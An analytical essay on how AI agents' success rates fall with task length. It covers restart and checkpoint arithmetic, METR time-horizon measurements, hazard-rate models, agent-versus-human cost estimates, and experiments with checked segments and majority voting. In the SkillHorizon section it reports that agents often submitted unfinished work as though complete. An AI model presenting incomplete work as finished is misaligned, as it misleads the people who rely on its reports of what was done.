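For a job that starts over, no fixed multiple is enough. If failures show only at the end, the budget allows at most b attempts, so the success rate is at most b · e^(−λt). With immediate detection there is time for more attempts, but the machine fails only λbt times on average during the budget, so the success rate is still at most

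(1 + λbt) · e^(−λt).

The exponential term wins as t grows, and the success rate tends to zero.

Dividing the budget B by the mean completion time E[X] also shows the contrast. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses such a ratio, called the relative budget, to analyse how language models learn from problems of different difficulty. For a long job that starts over, X is roughly exponential, so the success rate is about 1 − e^(−B/E[X]). A budget equal to the mean gives 63%, and a tenth of that budget still gives nearly 10%. For a long job with checkpoints, the success rate rises from almost 0% to almost 100% as the budget goes from a little below the mean to a little above it.

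### A fixed budget

If every task gets the same budget B, whatever its length, all the curves reach zero because no task longer than B can finish, but they do so at very different task lengths. One example is an agent with a half-life of two hours and a budget of 80 hours.

| Recovery rule | 50% horizon, failures noticed at once | 50% horizon, failures noticed at the end of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
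| Start the whole task over | 10.6 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Checkpoint every two hours | about 55 hours | about 40 hours |

With late detection, doubling the budget to 160 hours raises the first horizon from 7.8 to 9.3 hours and the second from about 40 to about 80 hours.

A benchmark with one time limit for all tasks would therefore show a steep drop in success even for an agent whose checkpoints work perfectly. The drop would come near B/m and would move if the limit were longer, so it does not measure the agent's half-life.

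P(X ≤ B) also gives no credit for an unfinished task, though its saved work can still be useful. In *Fixed-work vs fixed-time checkpointing*, Benoit (2025) studies machine time reserved for a fixed period T, where the aim is to save as much work as possible before the period ends so the job can continue in another reservation. If nothing fails and a save always takes time C, the last save should start at T − C. If the save time varies, allowing for the slowest possible save is safe but usually wastes some of the reservation.

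### A 16-hour task

For the same agent, with its half-life of two hours, a 16-hour task lasts eight half-lives, so one attempt succeeds with probability 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. Ten attempts raise the chance of success to 3.8%. If failures show only at the end of an attempt, this takes up to 160 hours of work, and 157 on average, because nearly all attempts fail. Stopping each attempt as soon as it fails leaves time for more attempts, which raises the success rate within 160 hours to about 18%.

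Now divide the task into eight two-hour segments, with a reliable check after each and up to five attempts per segment. A segment fails five times in a row with probability 1/32, so the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − 1/32)⁸ ≈ 78%.

This policy uses at most 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 hours of work, half the maximum for the ten whole attempts, and 28 hours on average. Reaching the same success rate with whole attempts would take 382 of them, or up to 6,112 hours.

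The success rate depends heavily on the number of segments. In each row below, the agent gets up to five attempts per segment, and therefore at most 80 hours in total.

| Division of the 16 hours | Chance that one attempt at a segment succeeds | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| One segment | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Two of 8 hours | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Four of 4 hours | 25% | 34% |
| Eight of 2 hours | 50% | 78% |
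| Sixteen of 1 hour | 71% | 97% |

These figures leave out the time for checks. If each check took half an hour, the policy with eight segments could need 100 hours and the one with sixteen could need 120.

The success rate also depends on how the agent may divide its attempts among segments. With a limit of five per segment, the agent can't use attempts left over from one segment on a later one. If the eight segments shared all 40 attempts, the chance of failure would fall from 22% to about one in 47,000. Even 19 shared attempts, or 38 hours of work, would give a success rate of 82%.

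For longer tasks a limit per segment is worse still, because the success rate (31/32)^n falls exponentially with the number of segments n. A 160-hour task has 80 segments. If it is allowed five attempts at each, it may use up to 800 hours but finishes only 8% of the time. With a shared budget of 480 hours it would almost certainly finish. The threshold result therefore applies to a shared budget. A separate limit for each segment has to grow with the logarithm of n to keep the success rate constant, so a task ten times as long needs three or four more attempts per segment.

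The same product appears in *Chronos* (2018), a framework for large data-processing jobs with deadlines, where a job succeeds only if all its N parallel tasks finish in time. The job's chance of success is therefore one task's chance raised to the power N. Extra attempts at slow tasks continue from the work already done.

A policy that minimizes the mean completion time may not give the highest success rate. Geist, Reynolds and Westall (1988), in *Selection of a checkpoint interval in a critical-task environment*, note that most earlier work assumed unlimited repairs and tried to maximize the share of time the machine was productive. They instead looked for checkpoints that maximize the chance of completing a critical task with a limited number of repairs. An AI agent with a fixed number of retries has the same problem.

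Zhao and colleagues tried checked segments on the 16-step chains of calculations described earlier. GPT-6 Astra completed 51 of 100 chains correctly without help. On another 100 chains, its work was checked after every four steps, and it returned to the last accepted result if the check failed. It completed 99 of these correctly, using the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain on average, including checks. These chains were unusually easy to check because a program outside the agent had condensed each four-step segment into a single formula.

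### Failures that a larger budget can't fix

The calculations with checkpoints assume that the agent can detect and undo every failure. Suppose instead that a fraction f of failures are fatal, because nobody notices them before the work is delivered or nobody can reverse them. For example, an agent might email a customer the wrong contract or delete the only copy of a file.

Take the most favourable case, in which a job resumes exactly where it stopped after every other failure. It runs for t hours and has λt failures on average, of which fλt are fatal. The number of fatal failures follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of having none is e^(−fλt). Any rule that repeats work can only add running time in which something can go wrong. Therefore

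P(success) ≤ e^(−fλt).

This formula doesn't depend on the budget. The success rate again declines exponentially with task length, but with a half-life 1/f times as long. If 5% of failures are fatal, the agent with a two-hour half-life can't have a 50% horizon above 40 hours, however many attempts it gets, and its success rate on the 16-hour task is at most 76%. If 20% are fatal, the limits are 10 hours and 33%. Reducing the fatal share from 5% to 1% raises the maximum horizon to 200 hours, so beyond a certain budget, improving the checks helps more than adding attempts.

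If the fatal failures are the irreversible ones, a policy comes closer to the bound when it fails less often along the way. With unlimited retries and immediate detection, a task of eight half-lives fails eight times on average if it is split into eight checkpointed segments and 255 times if it starts over after every failure, as in the earlier table of checkpoint intervals. If each failure has a 5% chance of being irreversible, the task succeeds 68% of the time with eight segments and 7% of the time when starting over.

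Zhao and colleagues derive an exact result for undetected errors. If each accepted step is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, a chain of n steps is correct with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Retries make q larger than one might expect, because each failed attempt gives the check another chance to accept a wrong result. Suppose the check in the 16-hour example misses 5% of failed segments but never rejects a good one. Half of all attempts fail, so 2.5% of attempts are wrong but accepted. The check accepts 52.5% of attempts in total, so q is 2.5/52.5, or about 4.8%. With five attempts per segment, the success rate drops from 78% to 56%.

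One remedy is to run several checks and accept a result only if they all approve it. If the checks err independently, each added check reduces q by a constant factor. Adding checks also rejects more good work, so the number of model calls grows slightly faster than the length of the chain. If each check rejects 20% of correct results and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the number of calls grows like n^1.16. But the errors may well not be independent when one model makes all the checks. If some wrong results always pass, adding checks helps much less.

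The quality of the check matters in experiments too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a small model trained to score an agent's attempts. The system makes several attempts at each task and keeps the one with the highest score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, choosing with Scout gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts and 80.9% when Gemini 3.0 Flash did. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8% of the time with a single attempt, so a weak judge can lose most of the benefit of extra attempts.

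In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated business tasks with a budget roughly proportional to task length. The models could make up to 1.5 times as many tool calls as a reference program had needed. Their average success rate still fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 22% on tasks about 16 times as long.

On its own, that decline is consistent with a budget below the threshold, but many agents stopped long before the budget ran out. In 54% of the failed final answers on the longest tasks, the agents had met less than a quarter of the task's goals and had more than half of their allowed tool calls left. More calls would hardly have helped those runs, because the agents submitted unfinished work as if it were finished.

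Spare calls did help in other cases. Among runs that had hit a failure within the reference number of calls, the extra allowance raised success from 14% to 71% on the shortest tasks and from 5% to 27% on the longest. Increasing retries at the same goal from three to seven made less difference. It raised the share of failed goals that agents eventually met from 84% to 88% on the shortest tasks and from 70% to 73% on the longest. Agents seem unable to fix some failures, and these are more common in long tasks.

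### Success at least once and success every time

The formula for k whole attempts gives the chance of at least one success, a measure known as pass@k. Someone who relies on an agent every day may care more about pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If one run succeeds with probability p, these are

1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives the example of a customer support agent that fails one request in three. Over ten independent requests, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it handles all ten correctly less than 2% of the time. Under a constant hazard, the chance that all k runs succeed is e^(−kλt), so the 50% horizon is the half-life divided by k. With ten runs, the horizon is a tenth of a half-life if all must succeed and 3.9 half-lives if only one must.

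A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to tell which of the k results is correct. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, one success in a thousand attempts may be enough. There may be no way to check advice to a customer, in which case only the first answer counts.

Checked segments combine the two measures, since every segment must succeed at least once in five attempts. Success rates multiply across whole tasks just as they do across segments. The eight-segment policy completes one 16-hour task 78% of the time but ten in a row only 8% of the time, the same rate as for a single 160-hour task.

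## What AI agents' measured success rates imply for starting over

Applying the restart formulas to an AI agent requires S(t), the chance that a single attempt at a task of length t succeeds. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether these measurements show an agent's risk of failure falling, rising or staying the same as it works. For long tasks, changing which of these patterns is assumed can change the expected number of attempts from six to several hundred.

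### How METR measures success

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of computing tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent they fitted a log-logistic curve,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is human time, h is the 50% time horizon and the slope β sets how sharply success falls around it. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in that study, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

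The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), about four engineers typically attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Agents usually get six runs per task, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The newest entry on that page, from May 2026, is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

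Estimates below that limit are rough too. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the current set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. A later correction to the fitting method cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR research note, 2026).

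### What one run already includes

In a METR run, an agent works through many steps until it submits a result or reaches a limit on tokens or time. A program then scores the result, so errors the agent repairs during the run don't count as failures. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

After an error, the agent continues the run from wherever it is, but each new run starts over with nothing saved. The success-rate curve therefore reflects both resuming and restarting, and the hazard that researchers fit to it is the rate of failures the agent doesn't repair. A model that makes fewer mistakes can have exactly the same curve as one that makes more but fixes more of them.

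If an operator repeats whole runs until one succeeds, the task still takes 1/S(t) attempts on average, provided the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. But the curve doesn't show how much the operator would gain by adding checkpoints, because the agent already recovers from some errors without them. METR also leaves out long tasks that split trivially into independent pieces, where checkpoints would be easiest to place. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

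### The case for a falling hazard

Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. He drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and found they fit about as well as log-logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 0.25 times the 50% horizon (15 minutes against 59). A constant hazard implies 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

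People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate on those was above 20%.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found falling hazards, with κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind as a result, mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

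Ord also warned that the data don't settle which curve to use. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. The choice therefore matters a lot to anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100.

Both curves may also be too smooth. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI agents. The extra 28 minutes add few failures, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. No exponential, Weibull or log-logistic curve has such a flat stretch in the middle. On tasks held back from the fitting, their curves predicted success better than a log-logistic baseline by all 12 of their measures, though not always by a clear margin.

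### Why one curve can't show how risk changes within a task

A curve across tasks compares an agent's results on short tasks with its results on other, longer ones. It never follows the same task as it gets longer, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard, as with the Weibull curve earlier. Suppose, for example, that each task has a constant hazard λ and that these hazards are exponentially distributed across tasks with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then

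∫ he^(−hλ) · e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h).

This is METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1, and its hazard, 1/(h + t), falls as task length increases. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve gives only a lower bound on k, the shape of the hazard within each task. The result assumes that every task has a Weibull hazard with the same k, multiplied by a difficulty factor that varies from task to task but whose distribution doesn't depend on task length. Some mix of difficulties then reproduces a Weibull curve with parameter κ if and only if k is at least κ. For a log-logistic curve, k must be at least β.

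Hamilton's estimate of k, say 0.7, therefore rules out hazards that fall very steeply within a task, with k below 0.7. The hazard could still fall gently, stay constant or rise. More runs of the same kind would make the curve more precise but wouldn't help to determine which of these is true.

A log-logistic curve has a slope of 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is about 0.25, at that boundary. The mixture of constant hazards above would produce a similar ratio, so Ord's original hypothesis could be true of each task even though the combined curve isn't exponential.

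### What repeated runs add

Zhao's way around the problem is to ask how often two runs of the same task both succeed. In his model, one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty factor and s sets the time scale. If the runs are independent given the task, both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) · t/s)^k).

The chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This still holds after averaging over difficulties, so the curve for two successes is the ordinary curve shifted along the time axis. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. The factor is less than 2 if the hazard rises and more than 2 if it falls.

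The differences are large enough to measure. For tasks as long as the 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve with slope 0.8 implies that two runs of the same task both succeed 36% of the time if the hazard within each task is constant, and 43% of the time if it rises with k = 2. The figure would be 25% if every task of that length had an even chance of success, and 50% if the agent always solved half of them and never solved the others.

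Zhao applied the method to METR's two public sets of runs, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. In the analyses he counts as evidence, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. He describes this as a failure to detect a fall, not proof that there is none.

Among leading models, the intervals for all five in the older data were entirely on the side of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. GPT-5's estimated factor was about 1.23. In the newer data, the intervals were entirely on that side for nine of ten models when he used all pairs of runs, and for three of five when he used only runs launched at different times. But when he kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, this held for none of the ten.

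That last result is a serious weakness, because one would expect measured times to be better than estimated ones. Smaller samples widen the intervals, which may explain part of the result, but the estimates of 1/k also changed. The median was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times. The full set gives a lower value than either part, so mixing the two kinds of task may push the estimate down, though Zhao could not analyse the same models in all three cases.

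The argument also needs several assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent of each other.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- The curve across tasks is log-logistic.
- Neither the number of runs nor the choice of tasks depends on the results in a way that distorts the comparison.

If a shared equipment fault makes several runs fail together, the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao found no sign that runs launched together agree more than others, but his simulations suggest that the test would usually miss a correlation of 0.1. Random errors in the human times would bias the estimate toward a falling hazard. The result about whether the hazard rises or falls doesn't require the Weibull form. Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, but the relation between two runs and one is short enough to check by hand.

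Reading k as a change in risk during a task also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. A two-hour task may instead be more than twice as difficult for the agent from the start. Both possibilities make two runs agree more often than a constant hazard would. To tell them apart, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and run each version repeatedly.

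Another analysis that Zhao cites, by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, shows the same agreement with less theory. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and the hazard were constant, it would have been four times shorter.

### Expected attempts under each curve

We assume for now that all tasks of a given length are equally hard for the agent and that runs are independent, so the mean number of attempts is 1/S(t). The three curves below have the same 50% horizon.

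| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of the horizon | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The horizon | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 times the horizon | 4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 times | 16 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 8 times | 256 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 16 times | 65,536 | 125 | 10 |

At eight times the horizon, one attempt succeeds 0.4% of the time under the first curve, 5% under the second and 16% under the third. These rates are far enough apart to distinguish in an experiment, if suitable tasks exist. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the tasks would have to take a person 96 hours, and the longest in METR's set take about 30. Older agents have attempted tasks eight times as long as their shorter horizons, but using those results means assuming that the shape of the curve hasn't changed since.

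Uncertainty about the horizon matters just as much if the hazard is constant. Judging from Lee's figures, METR puts GPT-5.2's horizon at about six hours. Zhao fits METR's data with different weights and a somewhat different selection of runs, and gets 17 hours. A 48-hour task would need 256 attempts on average with the first figure and seven with the second.

### Tasks of the same length aren't equally hard

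The table assumes that a 10% success rate means every task has a 10% chance of success. If tasks have different chances p, the mean number of attempts is the average of 1/p, which is at least as large as one divided by the average of p.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time on half of its tasks and 1% of the time on the other half. The easy tasks need 1.01 attempts on average and the hard ones 100, so the overall mean is about 50, although the average success rate of 50% would suggest two. One attempt per task finishes half of the tasks, and ten attempts finish only 55%. If even a small share of tasks can never succeed, the mean is infinite.

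METR's runs show that such differences are large. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome. If runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length, this would happen for about 60% of agent-task pairs. It happened for 83%.

METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time.

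The breakdown also suggests that a second attempt helps little. If the agent has an even chance of solving each task in the mixed third, and always solves or always fails each of the others, a first attempt succeeds half the time. After one failure, a second attempt succeeds only 17% of the time, because the agent never solves most of the remaining tasks. After two failures, a third attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 imply about 12% for the second attempt at the horizon, so the two calculations roughly agree.

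A task can fail six times in a row and still be possible. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all six would fail 53% of the time. Such a task would need ten attempts on average, while an impossible task would need infinitely many, so METR's usual six runs can't determine the mean number of attempts for the hardest tasks.

The mixture of constant hazards described earlier makes the problem worse. For tasks at the 50% horizon, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The number of attempts then follows the same power law, with exponent 1, as when job lengths and failure times have the same distribution. Its mean is infinite, even though 91% of tasks finish within ten attempts. For tasks eight times as long, only 30% finish within ten attempts and 60% within a thousand.

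The table's entry for the log-logistic curve, 6.3 attempts, is therefore the lowest mean compatible with that curve. The mean is infinite at every task length in Zhao's model when k exceeds the slope, and for the Weibull curve when k exceeds κ. These infinities come from a small share of extremely hard tasks, so they are not literal forecasts. The share of tasks finished after a given number of attempts is more useful in practice, and measuring it requires repeated runs.

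### What a finished task costs

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, turned Ord's constant hazard into a comparison with human wages. A person's cost grows in proportion to the length of a task, while an agent that keeps starting over needs exponentially more attempts. In the main example, the agent has a half-life of five hours and takes 80 steps per hour of human work at $0.22 per step. A person costs $150 an hour. The published formula is

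cost per finished task = steps × cost per step × context multiplier × 2^(t/half-life),

where the multiplier allows for steps that become more expensive as the context grows.

The agent costs in Stakenborg's table are higher than this formula gives. The formula omits the cost of human review, which Stakenborg lists among the parameters as 15% of the hourly wage, capped at four hours. Adding that cost, $22.50 per hour of task length up to $90, reproduces the published figures for one, two and eight hours. Several others still don't match, as the recalculated column shows.

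| Task length | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Agent cost, published | Agent cost, recalculated | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% | $17 | $21 | $75 |
| 1 hour | 87% | $43 | $43 | $150 |
| 4 hours | 57% | $195 | $225 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33% | $597 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $3,286 | $3,325 | $2,400 |
| 24 hours | 3.6% | $15,574 | $15,534 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $243,000 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

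The discrepancies are too small to affect the argument. The agent is cheaper up to about 14 hours, after which its cost rises steeply. However, the figures include only one review per finished task, and somebody also has to review the failed attempts to discover that they failed.

Stakenborg concludes that cheaper computing can't move this boundary much and that only a longer half-life can. The formula supports a weaker claim. Ignoring review and the context multiplier, the two costs are equal at

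t = half-life × log₂(human cost per hour / agent cost per hour).

Halving the price of a step therefore extends the boundary by one half-life, which is five hours here, while doubling the half-life doubles the boundary. With review and growing contexts included, a half-life of ten hours moves the boundary to about 27 hours, compared with the 40 to 60 that Stakenborg gives. Cutting prices by a factor of 25 moves it to about 37 hours. Stakenborg says prices have been falling by a factor of two to four per year, so prices matter more than the original argument implies.

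Stakenborg also notes that people can often use part of a failed attempt, that tests can catch errors before the end, and that checkpoints or cooperating agents may improve reliability. The half-life comes from software tasks and may not apply elsewhere. Stakenborg expects these caveats to help agents somewhat without changing the main result. Checkpoints can change it, though, because when a task is divided at regular, reliably checked points, the expected time to finish grows linearly with the task's length.

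The day after publishing the estimate, Stakenborg revised it in response to a comment from Ord about Hamilton's curves. With κ = 0.7, the 40-hour task costs about $14,000 in model calls instead of $180,000 (both figures leave out the growth in context). Stakenborg also added the cost of reviewing every attempt, at 20% of the time a person would need for the task. Review adds $30 per hour of task length to the agent's $17.60, which raises the total for the 40-hour task to about $37,000.

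The same prices give these break-even lengths:

| Fitted curve | Paying for model calls only | Also reviewing every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 15 hours | 8 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 25 hours | 10 hours |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 62 hours | 13 hours |

The choice of curve changes the answer by a factor of four if there are no reviews. Reviews make the choice matter much less, because the boundary is then at most two or three times the horizon, where the curves are still fairly close.

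These calculations again assume that all tasks of the same length are equally hard, but the break-even lengths don't depend on that assumption if the operator can give up. Suppose the agent tries once, and a person does the work if it fails. The attempt saves money on average if it costs less than S(t) times what the person would cost. This is the same condition as before, and it uses only the average success rate for tasks of that length. At these prices, an attempt must succeed at least 12% of the time to cover the cost of the model calls, or 32% if it also needs a review.

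Whether to try again depends on how tasks differ. For GPT-5 at its horizon, the 17% chance of success on the second attempt would justify paying for the model calls but not for the review. An operator who pays for reviews should therefore hand the task to a person after the first failure. The sums in Stakenborg's table are very large because the agent keeps retrying until it succeeds. Letting the agent try the 40-hour task once before hiring a person would add only about $950 in model calls.

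The five-hour half-life may be too long for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. It puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. With a constant hazard, those figures correspond to half-lives of 28 and 50 minutes. At Stakenborg's prices, and with every attempt reviewed, the agent would be cheaper only for tasks under about 45 minutes at Google or 80 at OpenAI. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who already knows the code would often be much faster.

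The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has also tried to measure the break-even point directly, meaning the amount of spending below which an agent is a better buy than human work. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their break-even points ranged from nothing to $3,300. This approach needs no success curve, because any gain in speed counts as progress. But it covers a single project, and the agents began with a program that people had already improved dozens of times.

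## Experiments on agents that restart and agents that resume

METR's runs all follow the same recovery rule, but a few experiments published since late 2025 vary it. Some use puzzles in which every step has a known right answer, and one uses engineering tasks.

### The price of a check

The most controlled test uses the 16-step chains of calculations that Zhao and colleagues gave to GPT-6 Astra. A program checks the result after every k steps and sends the model back to the last accepted result if it finds an error. With k = 1 it checks every step, and with k = 16 the model restarts the whole chain. Suppose a check costs as much as c model calls, and let ε be the error rate per step. Each attempt at a segment then costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. A chain of n steps has n/k segments, so its expected cost is

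T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k).

This is the earlier mean for checkpointed jobs whose failures show only at the end of a segment, plus the price of the checks.

From their error rate of about 4.9% per step, Zhao and colleagues forecast 1.051 attempts per segment with a check after every step and 1.222 with a check after every four steps. The model needed 1.049 and 1.208. The whole 16-step chain, as reported earlier, took 2.083 attempts against a forecast of 2.230. These three results imply error rates of 4.7%, 4.6% and 4.5% per step. The rate hardly changed as segments grew from one step to 16, as expected under a constant hazard, though 16 steps is a short range for testing this.

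The researchers assigned the check three prices: 1, 4 and 16 model calls. The formula gives these costs for a 16-step chain:

| Steps between checks | Model calls | Checks | Total cost, c = 1 | Total cost, c = 4 | Total cost, c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 84.1 | 286 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 24.4 | 39.1 | 97.8 |
| 8 | 23.9 | 3.0 | 26.9 | 35.8 | 71.7 |
| 16 | 35.7 | 2.2 | 37.9 | 44.6 | 71.4 |

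If each check is counted as equivalent to a number of model calls, the interval between checks that gives the lowest total is four steps for the lowest of the three values tested, eight for the middle value and 16 for the highest. The measured totals were lowest at the same intervals. Longer segments waste more work but need fewer checks. Checking only at the end and restarting the whole chain after a failure takes 11.8 more model calls than also checking halfway, but uses about 0.76 fewer checks. It therefore gives a lower total only if a check is equivalent to more than about 15.6 calls.

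Even then, restarting wins only because the chain is short. If k can take any positive value, the cheapest interval is

k* = ½ · (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε),

which doesn't depend on the length of the chain. At a price of 16 calls it is about 11.6 steps, and a 16-step chain doesn't divide well into segments of that length. A chain of 17 steps would already be cheaper in two parts. For a chain of 64 steps, restarting would cost the equivalent of about 1,980 calls, compared with 285 for a check every 16 steps.

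When checks take little time and errors are rare, k* is close to √(c/ε). This is the Young/Daly interval without the factor of 2 under the root, which is absent because errors are detected only at the check.

The formula also assumes that a check takes the same number of calls however long the segment is. That was true here because the program could condense any number of steps into a single formula, but a reviewer who has to read every step takes longer over a longer segment. If the number of calls per check is entirely proportional to k, the factor k + c becomes a multiple of k, and checking after every step always takes the fewest calls overall. If a check takes four calls plus one for each step it covers, the best interval falls from about seven steps to about five. Checks that take many calls therefore favour long segments only when most of those calls are needed regardless of the segment's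 length.

An agent can also combine frequent quick checks with rare thorough ones. Zhao and colleagues calculate an example in which 5% of steps are wrong, a perfect check takes two calls, and a quick check takes a fifth of a call but misses 1% of errors and rejects 5% of good steps. With only perfect checks, the agent needs at least 1.81 calls per step. With only quick checks, it needs 1.63, because each step must be checked twice to make the final result reliable enough. With a quick check after every step and a perfect one after every 51 steps, it needs 1.41.

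The researchers had chosen in advance to check after every four steps, the policy that gave 99 correct chains out of 100 in the earlier example. Their selection rule ranked it above alternatives such as voting and having the model check each step, and it proved to be the cheapest policy that met the 90% success target. These forecasts concern averages over many chains. Forecasts that allowed for hard and easy steps described the failures substantially better than those that assumed a single error rate.

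### A million steps without a checker

When no program can check the work, agreement between independent answers can serve as the check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, a model had to write out the whole solution, and success rates fell to zero beyond five or six disks, or about 63 moves.

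Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the call for the next move. In effect, it saved a checkpoint after every step. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without error.

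If an answer is right with probability p and competes with only one wrong answer, the right one gets d votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, taking a single answer per move gives practically no chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9% with just over three calls per move. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows slightly faster than the length of the task. Zhao and colleagues prove that, on a family of hard chains, no method that settles one step at a time without feedback can avoid this extra logarithmic factor. A perfect check on each step removes this factor.

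The cost also grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because calls count as votes for the same answer only if their whole sequences of moves match. One step per call is therefore cheapest in the formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive, as it is when the cost of a check is proportional to k. However, the formula leaves out the fixed cost of sending the same instructions with every call.

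Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent and the right answer is the most common one. Both conditions held for the Towers of Hanoi. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. Some moves in the full run were difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of sampling, but voting still got them all right.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports very different results on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two blocks of n pieces along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With one call per move and the same voting rule, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with n = 14, none with n = 15, and 96% with n = 16. Those puzzles take 224, 255 and 288 moves, so length can't explain the difference. The larger puzzles contain a few positions where the model is wrong more than half the time, so adding votes makes the wrong move more likely to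 win. Later calls receive only the resulting position, so they can't correct the mistake.

A reliable checker would make such positions much less of a problem. If the model gets a move wrong 60% of the time, retrying until the checker accepts an answer takes 2.5 attempts on average. Restarting the whole puzzle with the same voting rule wouldn't help, because the vote would fail at the same position again.

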